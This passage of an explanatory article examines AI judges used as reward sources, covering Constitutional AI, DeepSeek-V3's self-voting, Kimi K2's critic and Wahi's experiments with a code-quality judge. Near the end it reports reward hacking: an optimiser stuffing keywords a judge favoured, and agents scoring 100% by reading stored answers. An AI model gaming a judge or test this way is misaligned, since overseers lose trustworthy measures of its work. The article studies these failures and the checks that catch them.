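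In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge chose between them according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Under one principle, the judge chose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for the two answers became the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, then used it for reinforcement learning.

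The judge was not the policy itself but a pretrained model or, when it reasoned in writing, the helpful model from the first stage.

Bai and colleagues tested whether models could judge well enough by giving them 438 pairs of answers in which the better one was known. They had written 221 of the pairs for an earlier study, but the best models got well over 90% of those right, so they added 217 harder ones. Some of the new pairs tested whether a judge would prefer a harmless answer that engaged with the question to an evasive one. Accuracy rose with model size, and written reasoning raised it significantly for the larger models. Averaging the verdicts from five separate samples of reasoning raised it a little more. The researchers expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But they designed the test to see whether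 models can recognise good behaviour in general, so it doesn't measure how accurately the judge labelled the 182,831 pairs used in training.

Crowdworkers found the final model significantly more harmless than the model that entered the second stage, which suggests that the judge's labels were useful. They also found it more harmless than a model trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness. The second comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the workers who produced the older human labels had often rewarded evasiveness. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions.

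Too much training against these labels produced answers that were overly harsh or full of stock phrases, such as telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Using 16 principles instead of one made the reward model more robust. When the judge gave its verdict without written reasoning, its probabilities worked much better as labels than plain winners and losers. Zhai and colleagues later found the same with a much smaller model.

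### DeepSeek-V3: the model's own votes

The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further and used the votes of the model it was training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, trained with several sources of reward. A program checks the final answers to mathematics problems that have a definite result, and a compiler runs test cases for programming problems. DeepSeek uses these rule-based checks wherever it can because they are hard to exploit.

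Where rules don't work, DeepSeek used a reward model built from an earlier stage of DeepSeek-V3. This model compares an answer with a reference or, for tasks such as creative writing, assesses it without one. DeepSeek included written reasoning in the reward model's training data to make its rewards more reliable. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also had DeepSeek-V3 itself vote on answers, following the approach of Constitutional AI. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it used the votes alongside the reward model, which version of DeepSeek-V3 voted or how many votes it used in training.

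DeepSeek does disclose the model's judging accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs with known preferences. The scores are percentages.

| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one verdict | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
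| DeepSeek-V3, majority of six | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 was about as good a judge as the best commercial models of the time. Voting over several of its judgements helped most on reasoning, where DeepSeek can often check answers with rules instead of using the model as a judge. Even with voting, the model was wrong on about one pair in six on difficult chat, which is closer to the open-ended questions it judged in training.

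Voting also cut the error rate by only a fifth, from 13.0% to 10.4%. If each verdict had an independent 13% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of six verdicts would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Most of the errors must therefore recur when the model judges the same pair again, as Song and colleagues found with the larger Qwen-1.5 models. Training on the votes would reinforce these errors.

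RewardBench is older than DeepSeek-V3, so it contains no pairs of DeepSeek-V3's own answers. A later experiment suggests that DeepSeek-V3 may find these harder to tell apart. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 marked answers from three models, written under three kinds of prompt, for how well they met the user's goal. Its average marks for its own answers were between 4.92 and 5.00 out of 5, compared with 3.67 to 4.48 for those of Qwen and Kimi. The paper attributes this to self-preference bias, though DeepSeek's answers may have been better. Under one kind of prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave all of its own answers a 5, and identical marks can't be used to prefer one answer over another. Direct comparisons might produce preferences, but DeepSeek doesn't specify whether its votes compared answers or scored them separately.

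DeepSeek says self-voting significantly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations, but it gives no figure and reports no training run without the votes. It did publish such a comparison for another technique. Training DeepSeek-V2.5, the previous model, on data derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 74.6% to 83.2%.

The gains from one model to the next can't replace the missing comparison. DeepSeek-V3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 70.0%, up from 50.5% for DeepSeek-V2.5. But V3 also had almost three times as many parameters and different training data, and people had checked the non-reasoning answers used to fine-tune it, so self-voting could account for most of the 19.5-point gain or almost none of it.

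### Kimi K2: a critic trained on checkable tasks

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tried to keep the judge accurate as the policy changed. Its page about Kimi K2, a 2025 model, describes a system in which the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report. Mathematics and competitive programming tasks, whose answers a program can check, supply ordinary rewards.

According to a published summary of the technical report *Kimi K2*, the developers first fine-tuned the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, a step similar to Zhai and colleagues' preference augmentation. The critic then compares pairs of K2's answers to general prompts and ranks them using several sets of rubrics (lists of written criteria). Human annotators contributed one of these sets.

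Moonshot then uses K2's attempts at checkable tasks to keep training the critic. Another summary, *kimi K2*, describes this as a way to ground the critic's subjective judgements in verifiable performance. Suppose K2 writes eight solutions to a problem and a program finds that three are correct. Matching each correct solution with each wrong one gives 15 pairs, all written by the current policy, and the critic can learn to prefer the correct solution in each.

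The weak point is that skill at judging mathematics may not carry over to judging writing. A critic could learn to spot wrong solutions very well and still prefer research reports that are long or sound confident, because no mathematics problem would expose that preference. In Song and colleagues' study, most of the models that could check their own mathematics couldn't check a Sudoku grid, so skill at judging doesn't always carry over even between two tasks with definite answers. Kimi's report describes the mechanism but doesn't give the critic's accuracy, and accuracy on checkable tasks wouldn't show whether the critic judges writing well.

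Other developers have based their rubrics on outside evidence. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Baichuan-M2, a medical model that practises on simulated patients. Unlike a model that judges itself, it relies on a separate rubric generator to produce the criteria for assessing its replies over several turns of conversation. The survey classes this reward as human-grounded because medical records, real conversations and existing standards determine the criteria the evaluator learns.

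*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends combining a model's critiques with external validation when it is available, or using critics from different models. DeepSeek has external validation for mathematics and code, but DeepSeek-V3 votes on answers to open-ended questions, where those checks can't catch a bad verdict, such as a vote for a poor essay. In StraTA, by contrast, the environment checked every outcome.

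These accounts describe models from 2022 to 2025. Moonshot has since published a report on a successor, Kimi K3, and current practice may differ.

### A judge tuned on 15 examples

A small test can make a judge seem far more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve themselves by rewriting prompts. One model proposes a change to a prompt, and the system keeps the change if the results score at least as well as before. The models' weights stay fixed, but a bad judge can harm this process just as it can harm training.

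One of the judges rated code quality from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 code directories until its ratings exactly matched those of senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, which included those 15, the judge's ratings with the same prompt matched the reference ratings only 51.9% of the time.

The full-set figure still flatters the judge, because it includes the examples used for tuning. Eighty percent of 15 is 12 matches, and 51.9% of 54 is 28. If the judge gave the original 15 the same ratings both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Wahi gives the size of the tuning set as 10 in another passage, which would make it 20 of 44, or 45%.)

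Overfitting to the tuning set is the obvious explanation, but the source of the labels also changed. Engineers rated only the first 15 directories. The reference ratings for the other 39 came from a second model, which Wahi had tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. In some cases where the judge disagreed with that model, an engineer might have agreed with the judge. Wahi acknowledges the irony of using a model's labels in a paper that warns against trusting model judges.

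Neither percentage is comparable with the accuracy of a judge that chooses between two answers, because a guess among five marks is usually right much less than half the time. On the full set, the judge's ratings were off by 0.57 points on average.

Wahi tried five changes to the prompt, one after another, and measured each on all 54 directories.

| Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
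|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions of the marks | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| Maximum mark for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| Maximum mark for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| Explanation before the mark instead of after it | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the mark can justify it but not change it. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that reasoning before a verdict makes larger models better judges. The gain was five directories over the previous prompt but only three over the original one, and Wahi ran each version once. Repeating an unchanged test typically changed the result by at most one case.

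The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. One program allocated memory in a loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge rated it 4 out of 5 for robustness, with a comment praising its conventional style, while the engineers rated it 1. Another program contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge also rated that program 4, and its comments described the error handling as defensive. A policy trained on such ratings would learn to write tidy code even when the code didn't work.

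Something similar happened when Wahi's system optimised prompts against a different judge, which checked whether a model's explanations of contract problems agreed with those of human reviewers. The system found that this judge favoured certain keywords and added them to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding problems.

To find out whether a judge is good enough for training, a developer therefore needs many more than 15 test examples, none of which were used to tune the judge. Even if Wahi had never tuned the judge on those directories, 12 matches out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Estimating the rate to within 5 points either way can take about 400 examples. The examples should also be answers from the policy that the judge will train.

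Wahi's remedy is to let fixed checks overrule the judge. A program rejects any change that breaks set rules, a model reviews the rest, and the system undoes any change that lowers the measured pass rate. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. In one test of contract analysis, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers and 68.1% after losing access to them.

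Over about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. In six of the 13, the reviewing model had approved a change that then made the results worse, and one of those cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these six mistakes only because it measured the results after each change instead of relying on the reviewer's approval. These figures come from one engineer's account of models from a single family, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.
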